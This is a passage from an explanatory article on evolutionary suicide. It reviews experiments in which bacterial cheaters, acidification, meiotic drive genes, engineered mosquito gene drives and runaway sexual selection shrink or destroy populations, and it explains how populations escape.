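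Two chemostat cultures of normal cells settled at an optical density of about 0.30 and stayed there for the eight days of flow. Lynn and colleagues started four other cultures with 10% cheaters, let them grow for about two days with the pump off, and then turned it on. The density of all four fell steadily. Three dropped below the detection limit, and the fourth ended at about 0.05.

This comes very close to the strict definition of evolutionary suicide. The normal population was viable under the same conditions, and the cheaters spread because they grew faster than the cells that fed them. But a few cells were left in the three cultures when the experiment ended, and Lynn and colleagues grew living cheaters from the final samples for further tests. The remaining cells were probably too sparse to make the enzyme they needed, but the conclusion that they would all have washed out comes from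 the mathematical model.

### Why the cheaters cannot keep the culture going

Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2017), in *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, had already proved that a simple model of this system ends in extinction. If F is the growth rate that the digested food allows and D is the rate of dilution, then

growth of cooperators = qF − D

growth of cheaters = F − D

where q is the share of its food that a cooperator uses for its own growth. The rest goes into making the enzyme.

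Suppose q is 0.8, as in one of the paper's examples, and D is 0.12 per hour, as in the experiment. The cheaters' population is steady when F is 0.12, but the cooperators' is steady only when F is 0.15, so no supply of food can keep both steady. At 0.15 the cheaters grow by 0.03 per hour and reduce the food supply, while at 0.12 the cooperators shrink by 0.024 per hour. If the cooperators disappear, nobody makes the enzyme, and the cheaters starve. A culture with cheaters can therefore reach a steady state only when all the cells are gone. The proof holds however few cheaters there are at the start, and even if the dilution rate and the supply of food fluctuate within limits.

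A population of cooperators alone can persist in this model only if it starts with enough enzyme or digested food. In some conditions it dies out whatever it starts with. Because the population needs a minimum supply of enzyme, it can lose viability abruptly, as models of evolutionary suicide usually require.

One observation didn't fit the simplest expectation. The cheaters' share rose to about 80% in three of the cultures and then levelled off, although a variant with a constant advantage should approach 100%. Lynn and colleagues explain this with quorum sensing. A normal cell pays for the enzyme only while normal cells are common. Their fitted model puts the cost at

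Q = 0.61 × X² / (X² + 0.045²)

where X is the density of normal cells in grams of dry weight per liter, and Q is the fraction of its growth that a normal cell gives up. At the density of the healthy cultures, about 0.144, the cost comes to 56% of growth. At a tenth of that density it is about 6%, and at a hundredth it is less than 0.1%. So as normal cells become sparse they stop making protease and grow as fast as the cheaters. The ratio between the two then stays constant while both wash out. The cheaters' advantage disappears, but too late to help, because the density at which normal cells stop paying for the enzyme is also too low to feed the population.

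The cheaters leveled off at a higher share than the model predicted. Lynn and colleagues suspected that new mutations were the cause. They could tell whether a mutation had arisen in the added cheaters or in the normal cells, because only the added cheaters were resistant to an antibiotic.

| Culture | Density at the end | Share of cells without protease | Likely mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Below detection | About 80% | A faster-growing form of the added cheater |
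| 4 | Below detection | About 80% | A new, faster-growing cheater descended from normal cells |
| 2 | About 0.05 | Rose, then fell to a low level | Possibly a faster-growing cooperator |

They tested three cheaters from each of cultures 1, 3 and 4 against the original cheater. Eight of the nine had significantly higher relative fitness. For culture 2, they only simulated the suspected mutation. In the simulation, a faster-growing cooperator could reduce the cheaters' share without restoring the population's density.

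The model is a less reliable guide to other populations. Lynn and colleagues ran a million simulations with values drawn mostly from plausible ranges, and about 4.8% of them reproduced the broad pattern of the experiment. In many of the others, normal cells would not have persisted even on their own. They conclude that cooperators can sustain themselves in a chemostat only within a narrow range of conditions. The populations that cheaters destroyed were therefore already fairly close to conditions they could not have survived even without cheaters.

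### Mats that sink and yeast that lose their resilience

In still broth, some mutants of another species, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, produce a sticky polymer that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where oxygen is plentiful. In an experiment that Rainey and Rainey published in 2003, cells that didn't contribute to the structure spread within the mat, and it fell apart early. Lynn and colleagues count this as one of the rare direct observations of a collapsing tragedy. But cells can go on living in the broth below after the mat collapses, so the result is closer to the breakdown of a bee colony than to the extinction of a population.

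A later experiment applied selection to whole mats. *Life cycles fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014) describes 120 tubes, each holding a single mat, divided into 15 groups of eight. When a line failed to complete the life cycle the researchers had set, a randomly chosen survivor from the same group replaced it. About five of the eight lines in each group failed per generation. The experiment counted any failure to complete the cycle as extinction, so this rate doesn't measure how often cheaters destroy populations. But it shows how a species made up of many separate lines can continue while most of them are dying out.

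Cheaters can also weaken a population without visibly shrinking it. Some yeast cells, the cooperators, make an enzyme that breaks down sugar. Most of the product drifts away to neighbors, including cheaters that don't make the enzyme, but cooperators keep slightly more of it, which gives them an advantage when they are rare. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* (2013), Sanchez and Gore grew the two kinds together. Technology Networks reported that the mix could settle at nine cheaters to every cooperator, with a total population about as large as one made up only of cooperators.

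When Sanchez and Gore suddenly diluted the cultures much more heavily, all the populations of pure cooperators survived, but only one of the six mixed populations did. Selection had made the mixed populations less able to withstand a shock, but the shock itself came from outside, so this is not evolutionary suicide in the strict sense. Anyone who monitored only the number of cells would have missed the danger, because that number was almost the same even when 90% of the cells were cheaters.

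Sanchez and Gore found that small yeast populations could collapse even while selection was increasing the cooperators' share, because there were too few cells to produce enough sugar. Whether a population recovers thus depends on how fast selection improves it compared with how fast it shrinks.

### Death by acid, without a rival variant

The most complete extinctions in this literature happened without cheaters. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* on glucose in a medium with little buffer, the ingredient that resists changes in acidity. As the cells fed, they released acids that lowered the pH from a neutral 7 to about 4. Then they abruptly began to die, and after 24 hours none could form colonies.

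The population survived with ten times as much buffer, which confirms that the acid was killing it. With an intermediate amount, only sparse cultures survived, the opposite of an Allee effect. Slowing growth could therefore help. Less sugar saved the bacteria, and so did moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt. When Ratzke and colleagues moved a small part of each culture to fresh medium every day, populations with intermediate buffering swung between high and low numbers.

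They also looked for the effect in other soil bacteria. From 119 strains, they picked those that changed the acidity of their medium most and reported results for 21. Five died with little buffer but grew with more. Another four survived with little buffer but grew less well. Their figure of about a quarter for ecological suicide applies to these selected strains, so the proportion among soil bacteria in general may well be lower.

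This is mindless self-destruction but not evolutionary suicide, because no variant had to replace another. Selection might still explain why such bacteria exist. Ratzke and colleagues speculate that a cell gains by using glucose quickly, even if this eventually kills the population, because a slower cell would just leave more sugar for its neighbors. If so, evolutionary suicide produced the trait, and acidification is how it kills. To test this, someone would have to show that fast users of glucose take over when mixed with slow ones, and that the slow ones survive alone. Ratzke and colleagues left the evolutionary origin to future work, but they mention a suggestive case in *Burkholderia* bacteria. Normal cells use quorum sensing to switch their metabolism before they poison themselves, while mutants without quorum sensing fail to switch and die.

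### Cheaters that nobody supplied

One objection to the chemostat and *Myxococcus* experiments is that the researchers brought about the result by choosing a harmful mutant, adding it in a convenient amount, and keeping the population in conditions where it needed the shared product. Such experiments show that cheaters can destroy a population, but not that evolution would have produced the cheaters or let them spread.

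The objection is fairly weak where it concerns the origin of cheaters, because cheaters keep appearing without being added. Lynn and colleagues found none in their two cultures of normal cells when they started the flow, but eight days later 3% of the cells in one and 5% in the other no longer made protease. In culture 4, a cheater that had arisen from normal cells displaced the one the researchers had added. If the new mutants' only advantage is that they don't spend resources on making the enzyme, as the model assumes, then the theorem by Schuster and colleagues implies that the two cultures of normal cells would eventually have collapsed too, although they were still near their normal density when the experiment ended.

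Cheaters have also evolved in other bacterial cultures. *RhlR-mediated cooperation in cystic fibrosis-adapted isolates of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2024) describes an experiment in which four strains adapted to life in patients with cystic fibrosis grew on milk protein for 30 days, more than 100 generations. Cells that made no protease appeared in three of the strains. In two of the strains they became very common, and the cultures then produced fewer bacteria. *Wider Access to Genotypic Space Facilitates Loss of Cooperation* (2011) reports that cheaters also evolved over about 200 generations in cultures that began without them, where the shared product was a molecule that cells release to collect iron. Cheaters appeared sooner and became more common in strains with a higher mutation rate.

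But spontaneous cheaters usually don't destroy the population. In a standard laboratory strain of *P. aeruginosa* grown on milk protein, mutants without *lasR* always invade, although they typically reach only 20% to 30% of the population. The population collapses in some circumstances, when too few normal cells remain to reach a quorum. The experiments thus support the claims that harmful variants arise and spread without help, and that variants added by researchers can destroy a population. They give weaker support to the whole sequence, in which a variant arises, spreads and destroys the population without help.

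The objection to the experiment's conditions is stronger. Lynn and colleagues began with 10% cheaters, partly so that the damage would show in the time they had and partly to make interference from other mutations less likely. They acknowledge that this may have been too many for the normal cells to recover from. The vessel was also constantly stirred, so cooperators could not cluster together and keep more of the digested food among themselves. The result also depended on the dilution rate, because the population would not have collapsed with no outflow, and too much outflow would have washed out the normal cells even without cheaters.

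### How populations escape

Cheaters that start out rare have a disadvantage unrelated to cooperation. When a population enters a new environment, mutations that help cells cope with it are most likely to arise in whichever type is more numerous. If cheaters make up 1% of the cells and both types mutate at the same rate, 99 out of 100 such mutations will occur in cooperators. A cooperator with a large enough improvement can outgrow the cheaters even though it uses resources to cooperate and they don't. *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats* (Morgan, Quigley and colleagues, 2012) found this both in a model and in *P. fluorescens*. Cheaters could fail to invade in a new environment and, to a lesser extent, in the presence of a harmful virus.

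Waite and Shou (2012), in *Adaptation to a new environment allows cooperators to purge cheaters stochastically*, got a similar result with yeast engineered to lack the known ways of controlling cheaters. The original cheaters were fitter than the original cooperators, yet cooperators quickly took over some of the cultures because they had acquired better mutations than the cheaters they lived with. This protection depends on chance, and in Lynn's cultures the best new mutations often occurred in cheaters instead.

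In the *Myxococcus* experiment, one mixed population came close to collapse but was saved when a cheater mutated into a new cooperator, which *MyxoEE-2* calls Phoenix. Phoenix formed spores without help, displaced the original cooperator, and was resistant to the cheater from which it had descended. Live Science attributes its success to a single mutation and reports that Phoenix produced more surviving cells than either strain in the original mixture.

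Cooperators can also evolve to suppress cheaters, which biologists call policing. Infection Control Today's *'Policing' Stops Cheaters from Dominating Groups of Cooperative Bacteria* (2011) describes an experiment by Manhes and Velicer in which *Myxococcus* cooperators evolved to do this. The cheater did not evolve, so it couldn't develop a defense. How the policing works is still unclear, although *The Limits of Our Explanation* mentions a substance that inhibits the cheaters as the likely cause. *A toxin-mediated policing system in Bacillus optimizes division of labor* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) identifies a toxin in *Bacillus velezensis* that penalizes cells that don't contribute to the shared products.

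Some claims that microbes police cheaters have not held up. Several researchers had proposed that normal *P. aeruginosa* cells poison cheaters with cyanide. In *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide*, Smith, Cozart and colleagues (2019) found that cheaters resisted cyanide as well as normal cells did, and grew equally well whether or not the cooperators beside them produced it. A poison that works in a flask might also fail in a chemostat, where the flow would dilute it.

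Differences between strains can limit how far a cheater spreads. A *Myxococcus* cheater may exploit the strain it arose from, but *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* presents evidence that cooperators which evolved apart from that strain can resist it. So a cheater that ruins one local population may have little effect on another.

A crash can itself remove cheaters. If the few surviving cells happen to be cooperators, the population regrows without cheaters, which may be how some of Fiegna and Velicer's mixtures survived. The most recent work in *Myxococcus* examines such bottlenecks, in which numbers repeatedly fall to a small fraction. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) compared severe bottlenecks with mild ones and measured four cooperative traits. Severe bottlenecks favored growth and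 the formation of fruiting bodies, but not predation or germination. In AZoLifeSciences' *Cooperation's Fate* (2026), Kalathera suggests that bottlenecks would be a good way to purge cheaters and notes that floods and forest fires cause them in nature. Bottlenecks are a risky form of protection for any single population, because the few survivors may all be cheaters. They work much better for a species with many separate populations, because groups of cooperators can recolonize the places that cheaters have emptied.

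## Can a gene spread while destroying the population that carries it?

The cheaters in the bacterial experiments were whole cells that outgrew their neighbors. Selection can also act on genes that share a body, and this has wiped out entire caged populations of flies and mosquitoes.

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and each egg or sperm gets one of the two, normally with even odds. These even odds expose competing genes equally to selection, as American Scientist's *Tracking Down a Cheating Gene* explains, so a gene usually spreads only if it helps its carriers leave more offspring. Some genes, called driving genes, get into more than half of a carrier's offspring, often by destroying the sperm that carry the other copy. Biologists call this meiotic drive, after meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm.

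A driving gene can spread even when it harms its carriers. Suppose carriers have one copy and pass it to 95% of their offspring instead of the usual 50%. That is 1.9 times the usual rate, so a rare driver spreads as long as its carriers have more than about 53% as many offspring as other individuals. A rare driver that reduced its carriers' offspring by 40% would still become 14% more common each generation, while an ordinary gene with the same effect would soon disappear.

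### A Y chromosome that produces only sons

In fruit flies, malaria mosquitoes and mammals, females normally have two X chromosomes and males have an X and a Y, so the father's sperm determines the sex of the offspring. A driver on a sex chromosome therefore changes the ratio of males to females. According to *Selfish genetic elements*, Sergey Gershenson recognized in 1928 that this could lead to extinction, and the biologist W. D. Hamilton modeled it formally in 1967.

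Hamilton considered a Y chromosome whose carriers father only sons. A carrier passes his Y to all of his offspring, while a normal male passes his to half. If both have the same number of offspring, the ratio of carriers to other males doubles every generation.

The figures in the next table come from simple arithmetic, not from Hamilton's paper. The population starts with 1,000 females and 1,000 males, and one of the males has the driving Y. Mating is random, each female has four offspring that survive to breed, and food and space are unlimited.

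| Generation | Females | Males with the driving Y | Daughters among these males' and the other males' offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 31,000 | 3% | 48% |
| 10 | 422,000 | 51% | 25% |
| 12 | 273,000 | 80% | 10% |
| 15 | 2,700 | 97% | 1.5% |
| 17 | 5 | 99% | 0.4% |

If females have four offspring each, they replace themselves only if at least a quarter of the offspring are daughters. The share of daughters drops below a quarter at about the tenth generation, when the population has more than 400 times as many females as it started with. Seven generations later, five females are left. Their offspring would be about 19 males and probably no females.

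The driving Y gains because only sons carry it. The rest of a carrier's genes do badly, since his sons compete for fewer and fewer females. But the driver's advantage arises when sperm are made, so it doesn't weaken as the population shrinks. The driving Y doubles relative to the normal Y each generation, whether there are a million females or ten. It can therefore cause extinction without an abrupt collapse, like the pathogens that Boldin and Kisdi studied.

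Whether the population survives depends on the strength of the drive, though. *Evolution of sex-ratio* gives a general rule for a Y chromosome whose carriers have sons as a share ½ + δ of their offspring. The ratio of carriers to other males grows by a factor of 1 + 2δ each generation. If 60% of carriers' offspring are sons, δ is 0.1 and the factor is 1.2. Starting from one male in 1,000, this Y reaches half of the males in about 38 generations and eventually takes over. But females with four offspring would still have 1.6 daughters each on average, so the population would survive.

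Drivers on the X chromosome have the opposite effect, so a male carrier fathers only or mostly daughters. *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis* reran Hamilton's model for such a driver. With complete drive, the population expanded briefly and then died out. A population can grow at first because extra daughters become extra mothers and one male can fertilize several females, so the shortage of males becomes harmful only later.

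Most known sex-chromosome drivers are on the X and few are on the Y, a pattern that *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans* reports in fruit flies, mosquitoes and rodents. Driving Ys might be rare because they destroy the populations in which they arise. A simpler possible explanation is that genes on the sex chromosomes can be inactive while sperm form, which has frustrated attempts to engineer a driving Y in mosquitoes.

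### Fruit flies in cages

The geneticist T. W. Lyttle tested Hamilton's idea in the 1970s. He had no suitable driving Y, so he made a substitute from Segregation Distorter, a natural driving gene on the second chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. He used flies in which this chromosome was joined to the Y, so the driver carried the Y along with it and the males fathered only sons.

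Lyttle let these males compete with normal males in population cages. In *Experimental population genetics of meiotic drive systems. I* (1977), he reported that they increased much as a simple model of selection predicted, until the populations had too few adult females to continue. The populations generally went extinct within about seven generations. This is faster than in the table above, but the time depends heavily on the driver's starting share. If a tenth of the males carried the driver at the start, and their ratio to normal males doubled each generation, they would make up 93% of males after seven generations.

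Some males of the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry a naturally occurring driver, an X chromosome called SR (for "sex ratio") that kills all their Y-bearing sperm. These males father only daughters, and every daughter inherits SR. In *Polyandry prevents extinction* (2010), Price, Hurst and Wedell asked whether polyandry, the mating of females with more than one male, protects a population against SR.

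Researchers limited females to one mate in some populations and let them mate with several males in others. Over 15 generations, five of the 12 single-mating populations ran out of males and died out, the first after nine generations, according to the University of Exeter's *Does promiscuity prevent extinction?* None of the multiple-mating populations died out, and SR was much rarer in them.

The protection arises because the drive kills half of a carrier's sperm, leaving him fewer to compete with another male's sperm inside the same female. SR therefore loses much of its advantage when females mate more than once, even if they don't recognize or avoid carriers.

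The comparison makes this experiment strong evidence for evolutionary suicide. The populations that died out did so because a natural gene had spread through them, while the same species persisted in the same laboratory when females could mate with several males. However, the researchers had to prevent the multiple mating that usually happens in the wild, and seven of the 12 single-mating populations survived the 15 generations.

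*X chromosome drive is constrained by sexual selection and influences ornament evolution* describes a similar experiment with stalk-eyed flies. A driving X again increased rapidly in lines where each female had a single mate, and some of those lines would have died out if the researchers hadn't set a minimum number of breeding males. The number of offspring was highest when about 70% of the breeding flies were female, and fell when the bias became stronger. A population can therefore be growing while a driver that produces extra daughters is leading it to extinction.

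### Mosquitoes with an engineered driver

The genes that destroy populations most completely are ones people designed to do so. Only female mosquitoes bite, and a driving gene that made females sterile could reduce the number of mosquitoes that spread malaria. Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018) tested such a gene in *Anopheles gambiae*, a major carrier of malaria in Africa, and reported the results in *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*.

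The driver is a gene that copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one. It sits inside *doublesex*, a gene that directs sexual development, and produces an enzyme that cuts the intact *doublesex* on the matching chromosome. The cell often repairs the cut by using the chromosome with the driver as a template, which leaves the cell with two copies of the driver. This happens in the cells that make eggs and sperm, so males with one copy passed the driver to about 96% of their offspring and females to about 99%. Males remained fertile, but females with two copies developed a mixture of male and female features, couldn't feed on blood and laid no eggs.

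Kyrou and colleagues set up two cages, each with 600 mosquitoes, and started the driver at 12.5% of the gene copies. In one cage it reached 100% in generation 7, and generation 8 produced no eggs. In the other it stayed at around 65–70% for several generations before reaching 100% in generation 11, and generation 12 produced no eggs. The researchers restocked each generation with 650 eggs chosen at random, so the experiment didn't test how the size of a wild population would respond to the loss of fertile females.

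Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021) tested the driver under more natural conditions in *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*. Their cages held 4.7 cubic meters, generations overlapped, and the mosquitoes had room to swarm and search for food. All four populations that received the driver died out 245 to 311 days later. Two control populations survived and produced an average of more than 10,000 eggs over the final month.

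These experiments showed the full sequence, which the bacterial cultures had not quite completed. The normal populations were viable, but those with the driver died out, leaving no mosquitoes to recover. The driver spread even though it greatly reduced the number of eggs some carriers laid. Hammond and colleagues estimated that daughters of males with the driver laid about 65% fewer eggs than normal females. The males' sons were unaffected, so the average carrier still had enough offspring for the gene to become more common.

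Counting eggs alone would have given little warning, because egg production fell clearly only after the driver made up more than 90% of the gene copies. The drop came this late because a female needs two copies to be fully sterile. If mating is random, about 25% of females have two copies when the driver's share is 50%, and about 81% do when it is 90%.

An earlier driver in the same species, which disrupted a different fertility gene, became more common at first but then failed. When a cell repairs the driver's cut, it sometimes leaves a small mutation that prevents further cutting without breaking the gene. Researchers could detect these resistant variants by the second generation. *Modelling the suppression of a malaria vector using a CRISPR-Cas9 gene drive* reports that selection then favored them and the driver declined.

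The target site in *doublesex* makes this less likely, because most mutations there stop the gene from working. Kyrou and colleagues found several mutations at the site, and Hammond and colleagues found three, but none restored female fertility and none spread. Wild populations are far larger than caged ones, so they have many more chances to produce a mutation that restores fertility and spreads. Kyrou and colleagues decline to call their driver resistance-proof.

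Nobody has yet tested a gene drive on a wild population. Target Malaria, an international research consortium, reports that all gene-drive research still takes place in controlled laboratory conditions, and it hopes to run field trials by 2030. It aims to reduce the numbers of a few mosquito species enough to stop malaria transmission. The motive is strong, since its *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026) reports 270 million malaria cases in African Union states in 2024. According to MESA's *Target Malaria Ac(PMB) trial support*, the government of Burkina Faso ended the project's work there in August 2025, less than two weeks after a small release of modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive.

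Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* describes a different project, which would make mosquitoes less able to transmit malaria instead of removing them. The first field trials could begin in early 2027 without the gene drive, which the researchers would add only if the antimalarial change proved safe and effective.

The engineered driver is poor evidence about how often evolution produces such genes, because its designers wanted the population to collapse and chose a target where resistance would be difficult. Once the first carriers were in the cage, though, biased inheritance was enough to spread the gene. Lyttle's driving Y was artificial too. The SR chromosome is better evidence that a gene can arise without design and then destroy a population, although it did so only where researchers controlled the mating.

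### Why most drivers do not end in extinction

A driver that distorts the sex ratio also creates selection against itself. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so when only a quarter of adults are female, the average female has three times as many offspring as the average male. A suppressor, a gene that disables the driver, can then spread because its carriers produce more of the rare sex. Its advantage increases as the imbalance gets worse, and it rescues the population only as a by-product.

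Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, describe a driving X chromosome called *Paris* that spread over about two decades from southeast Africa through populations of the fly *Drosophila simulans*, as far north as Egypt. It quickly became common wherever it arrived, and females greatly outnumbered males. Within years, suppressors on other chromosomes followed and returned the sex ratio to normal. The driver and its suppressors are still spreading.

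A suppressor has to be present, or arise, before the population is gone. In the driving-Y example, daughters fall to a quarter of births at about the tenth generation, which leaves roughly seven generations for a suppressor to take effect. Lyttle (1981), in *Experimental population-genetics of meiotic drive systems .3*, found that caged flies normally accumulated suppressors gradually, but his simulations showed that strong drive could destroy a population before suppressors built up.

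One of his populations escaped extinction by accumulating flies with two X chromosomes and a Y, which are female. About 4% of their eggs contained both Xs, and such an egg becomes a daughter even when a Y-bearing sperm fertilizes it. Males with the driving Y could therefore father daughters. In the simulations, this stabilized a population at about 60% males, however strong the drive was.

Suppressors can also hide how common drivers are. An isolated subspecies of *D. pseudoobscura* carries a driver called *Overdrive*, but other genes in the subspecies suppress it completely. Researchers discovered the driver only when they crossed the subspecies with other flies and the hybrid males fathered mostly daughters. Other species may carry drivers that once threatened them and now have no visible effect.

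SR is harder to explain because nobody has found a suppressor for it. The chromosome is probably more than a million years old, and researchers conducted surveys from the 1940s to the 2010s in the places where resistance should have evolved. Price and colleagues suggest that SR may have survived a long series of suppressors and become too complex to disable easily. SR includes a block of more than 2,100 genes that rarely mix with those on the normal X, so changes that strengthen the drive can accumulate together. This explanation is still a conjecture because the genes responsible for the drive are unknown.

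Yet SR has not taken over in the wild. It makes up about 30% of X chromosomes near the US-Mexico border, becomes rarer farther north and is absent in Canada. This pattern has changed little in 70 to 80 years. Simple models predict that an unsuppressed driver this strong should spread until the flies run out of males, and laboratory populations whose females mate only once can run out of males in nine generations.

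Multiple mating probably accounts for much of the difference. For *Does polyandry control population sex ratio via regulation of a selfish gene?* (2014), Price, Bretman and colleagues caught females at seven sites and tested the paternity of their offspring. The share of females that had mated with more than one male ranged from 52% at a site in Arizona to 92% at one in Montana, and SR was rarer where females had more mates. The difference in mating persisted after 40 generations in the laboratory, so it was partly genetic.

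Data from seven sites can't rule out another cause that varies from south to north. Laboratory results make the explanation more convincing. When an SR male and a normal male mated with the same female, the SR male fathered only 6% to 53% of the offspring, depending on the normal male's origin and which male mated first. SR's share at the sites also declined at about the level of multiple mating that prevents its spread in cages. But modelling suggests that differences in mating alone wouldn't keep SR at a stable intermediate frequency.

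Harm to females may limit the spread of SR. Larner, Price and colleagues (2019), in *An X-linked meiotic drive allele has strong, recessive fitness costs*, measured the offspring of females with zero, one or two copies of SR. Females with two copies had fewer than half as many offspring as the others, while a single copy had no significant effect. When SR is rare, almost every female that carries it has one copy. As it becomes common, more females have two, and the harm grows until it balances the gain from drive. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on this harm, so the explanation is plausible but not settled.

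### The mouse t haplotype

House mice carry a driver called the t haplotype, which doesn't change the sex ratio. It is a long block of genes, inherited together, on chromosome 17, which is not a sex chromosome. In a male with one copy, it impairs the sperm that carry the normal chromosome, so typically 90% or more of his offspring inherit it. With many versions of t, embryos that inherit the same version from both parents die before birth. Males that survive with two copies are sterile.

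In the early 1960s, the American geneticist Richard Lewontin noticed that t was rarer in wild mice than expected from its drive, the embryo deaths and the sterility. House mice live in small breeding groups, and he proposed that t sometimes became so common that all the males in a group were sterile. The group then died out along with its copies of t, and mice from elsewhere could take its place. George Williams accepted this explanation, although he rejected most claims about selection between groups.

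Later work suggests that females mating with several males may keep t rare without any group dying out. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* followed mice descended from 12 animals, four of them carriers, that founded a population in 2002. If each female had mated with only one male, about 66% of newborns should have carried t, but 11.8% of the 3,126 newborns did. In laboratory tests, carrier males fathered only about 11% of the offspring when they competed with normal males for the same female.

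With that handicap, the model predicted that t would disappear if the rate of multiple mating exceeded 58%, and the estimated rate was 60.9%. The threshold could lie anywhere from 52% to 74%, so the estimated rate may not exceed it, but t had been declining since the population began. Competition between sperm is enough to explain why t is rare in this population, though Lewontin's process may still operate in others.

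Mice without a driver can recolonize a place where it has destroyed the population, but carriers can also take it to groups where it is still rare. *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system* found that mice carrying t tend to disperse more, which might help t leave populations where multiple mating limits its spread.

Local extinction might also limit SR in flies, but Price and colleagues find too little evidence to judge, and the drive-induced extinctions they cite happened in laboratories. Local extinctions would be easy to miss in the wild, because *D. pseudoobscura* is abundant and flies well, and newcomers could refill a patch of forest soon after its last males had died.

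## Does sexual selection drive species extinct?

A driving gene gains its advantage when sperm form, before its carrier has competed for a mate. Competition for mates produces sexual selection, which can favor traits that shorten an animal's life. A male bird with a long tail may be easier for a hawk to catch, but if females prefer him, he can leave more young than a plainer male who lives longer. People have blamed such traits for extinctions, most famously that of the Irish elk. Models suggest that an ornament rarely destroys a population if it harms only males, and that the risk is much greater if it harms females.

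### How a preference and an ornament escalate

Males benefit from an ornament that females like, but it is less clear why females would keep preferring one that makes males less likely to survive. The British geneticist R. A. Fisher proposed an answer that biologists call runaway sexual selection. As Mead and Arnold (2004) explain in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, a female who picks a highly ornamented male tends to have sons with the ornament and daughters with the preference. Each son or daughter can carry genes for both traits while showing only one, so the two kinds of gene end up in the same animals. When ornamented sons win more mates, they also spread the preference, and as the preference becomes more common, ornamented males gain a larger mating advantage.

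UC Santa Cruz's *Runaway Sexual Selection* works through the first step with simple numbers. Each animal has one copy of each gene. Half the males are ornamented, half the females always choose ornamented males, and the other females choose at random. Ornamented males therefore get three-quarters of the matings, an average of 1.5 each, while plain males average 0.5.

Continuing the same arithmetic shows how the preference spreads. In the next generation, the ornament gene has risen from 50% to 62.5%, while the preference gene is still at 50%. But 69% of the offspring with the preference gene also have the ornament gene, compared with 56% of those without it, because every choosy mother chose an ornamented father. One generation later, the preference gene has risen to just over 51%. It doesn't benefit the females that carry it, but it spreads because it is slightly more common in the males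 that win mates.

Fisher's argument was verbal, and theorists could not confirm it until Lande (1981), in *Models of speciation by sexual selection on polygenic traits*, treated the ornament and the preference as traits that many genes affect. In his model, as Mead and Arnold summarize it,

change in average ornament = ½ × G × β

change in average preference = ½ × B × β

where β is the total force of selection on the ornament, including its effects on both mating and survival. G is the amount of genetic variation in the ornament, and B measures how strongly genes for the ornament and the preference occur together. The factor of ½ is there because selection acts only on males. The preference has no advantage of its own, so it changes only because the ornament does.

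Evolution stops where the gain in matings exactly offsets the loss in survival. For one kind of preference, *Runaway evolution from male-male competition* writes this balance as

ornament = θ + (b/c) × preference

where θ is the ornament size that is best for survival, b is the strength of sexual selection, and c is the strength of the natural selection that opposes it. The balance is a line, so there is a possible resting place for every strength of preference. The population settles on the line if (B/G) × b is less than c, and runs away from it if (B/G) × b is greater than c.

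To see why, suppose that b and c are both 0.1 and that females prefer tails longer than the males have. Each extra centimeter of tail adds 0.1 to the force of natural selection against longer tails. The preference also increases by B/G. If B/G is 0.4, that increase adds only 0.04 to the force of mate choice, so evolution slows down and stops. If B/G is 1.2, the increase adds 0.12, so every step makes the next one larger.

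Lande thus proved that runaway can follow from ordinary inheritance. His model could not have shown that runaway leads to extinction, because it assumes that every female mates and that her preference does not affect how many young she has. In the equations, tails could grow until hardly any males survived, and the females would still produce as many young as before.

The American biologist Mark Kirkpatrick reached a related result in 1982 with just two genes, one for the ornament and one for the preference. *Evolution by Fisherian Sexual Selection in Diploids* (Greenspoon and Otto, 2009) describes the lines of equilibria he found. In an invented example, suppose ornamented males are 20% less likely to survive, and choosy females are three times as likely to mate with a surviving ornamented male as with a plain one. The ornament dies out if fewer than 12.5% of females are choosy, and spreads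 to all males if more than 30% are. In between, both kinds of male persist, and the line of equilibria gives the balance between them for each share of choosy females.

Sexual selection can therefore maintain an ornament that makes males less likely to survive. In Kirkpatrick's model, it cannot exaggerate the ornament further because the ornament has only two forms. A new preference for a harmful ornament also has to become common enough to pass the threshold, which may take luck or an earlier period when the ornament was useful.

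It is unclear how often runaway happens in nature. In simulations for *Evolution of female multiple mating*, preference and display consistently escalated to the limit the program allowed when neither lowered fitness. But in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, none of the simulations with one kind of preference met Lande's condition for runaway. Being choosy can take up a female's time and energy or put her in danger. According to *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations*, such drawbacks typically reduce the line of resting places to a single point, although runaway remains possible. Mead and Arnold suspect that most populations settle down, because runaway requires more extreme genetic values.

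### Why a costly ornament is not yet suicide

A runaway ornament makes males less likely to survive, but the population dies out only if too few males are left to fertilize the females. Kokko and Brooks (2003), in *Sexy to die for?*, argue that selection will stop favoring the ornament before this happens if the environment is constant and only males are harmed.

Selection favors a larger ornament only if males with it mate more times over their lives than males with a smaller one. If the larger ornament halves a male's breeding life, he must mate more than twice as often each year as a male with the smaller one. If it cuts his breeding life to a hundredth, he must mate more than 100 times as often. But when very few males survive, a male with a small ornament has plenty of females available and almost no rivals, so no other male can mate 100 times as often as he does.

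The argument would fail if one ornamented male could keep all the females away from every other male, which Kokko and Brooks consider unlikely. It would also fail if females refused plain males altogether, but selection would act against such a strict preference because a female who stays unmated leaves no daughters to inherit it. Kokko and Brooks do mention a 2002 model by Houle and Kondrashov in which evolutionary suicide appears possible when females choose mates for their genetic quality.

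A driving Y chromosome has no such brake, because its advantage doesn't depend on how many mates are available.

### The Irish elk

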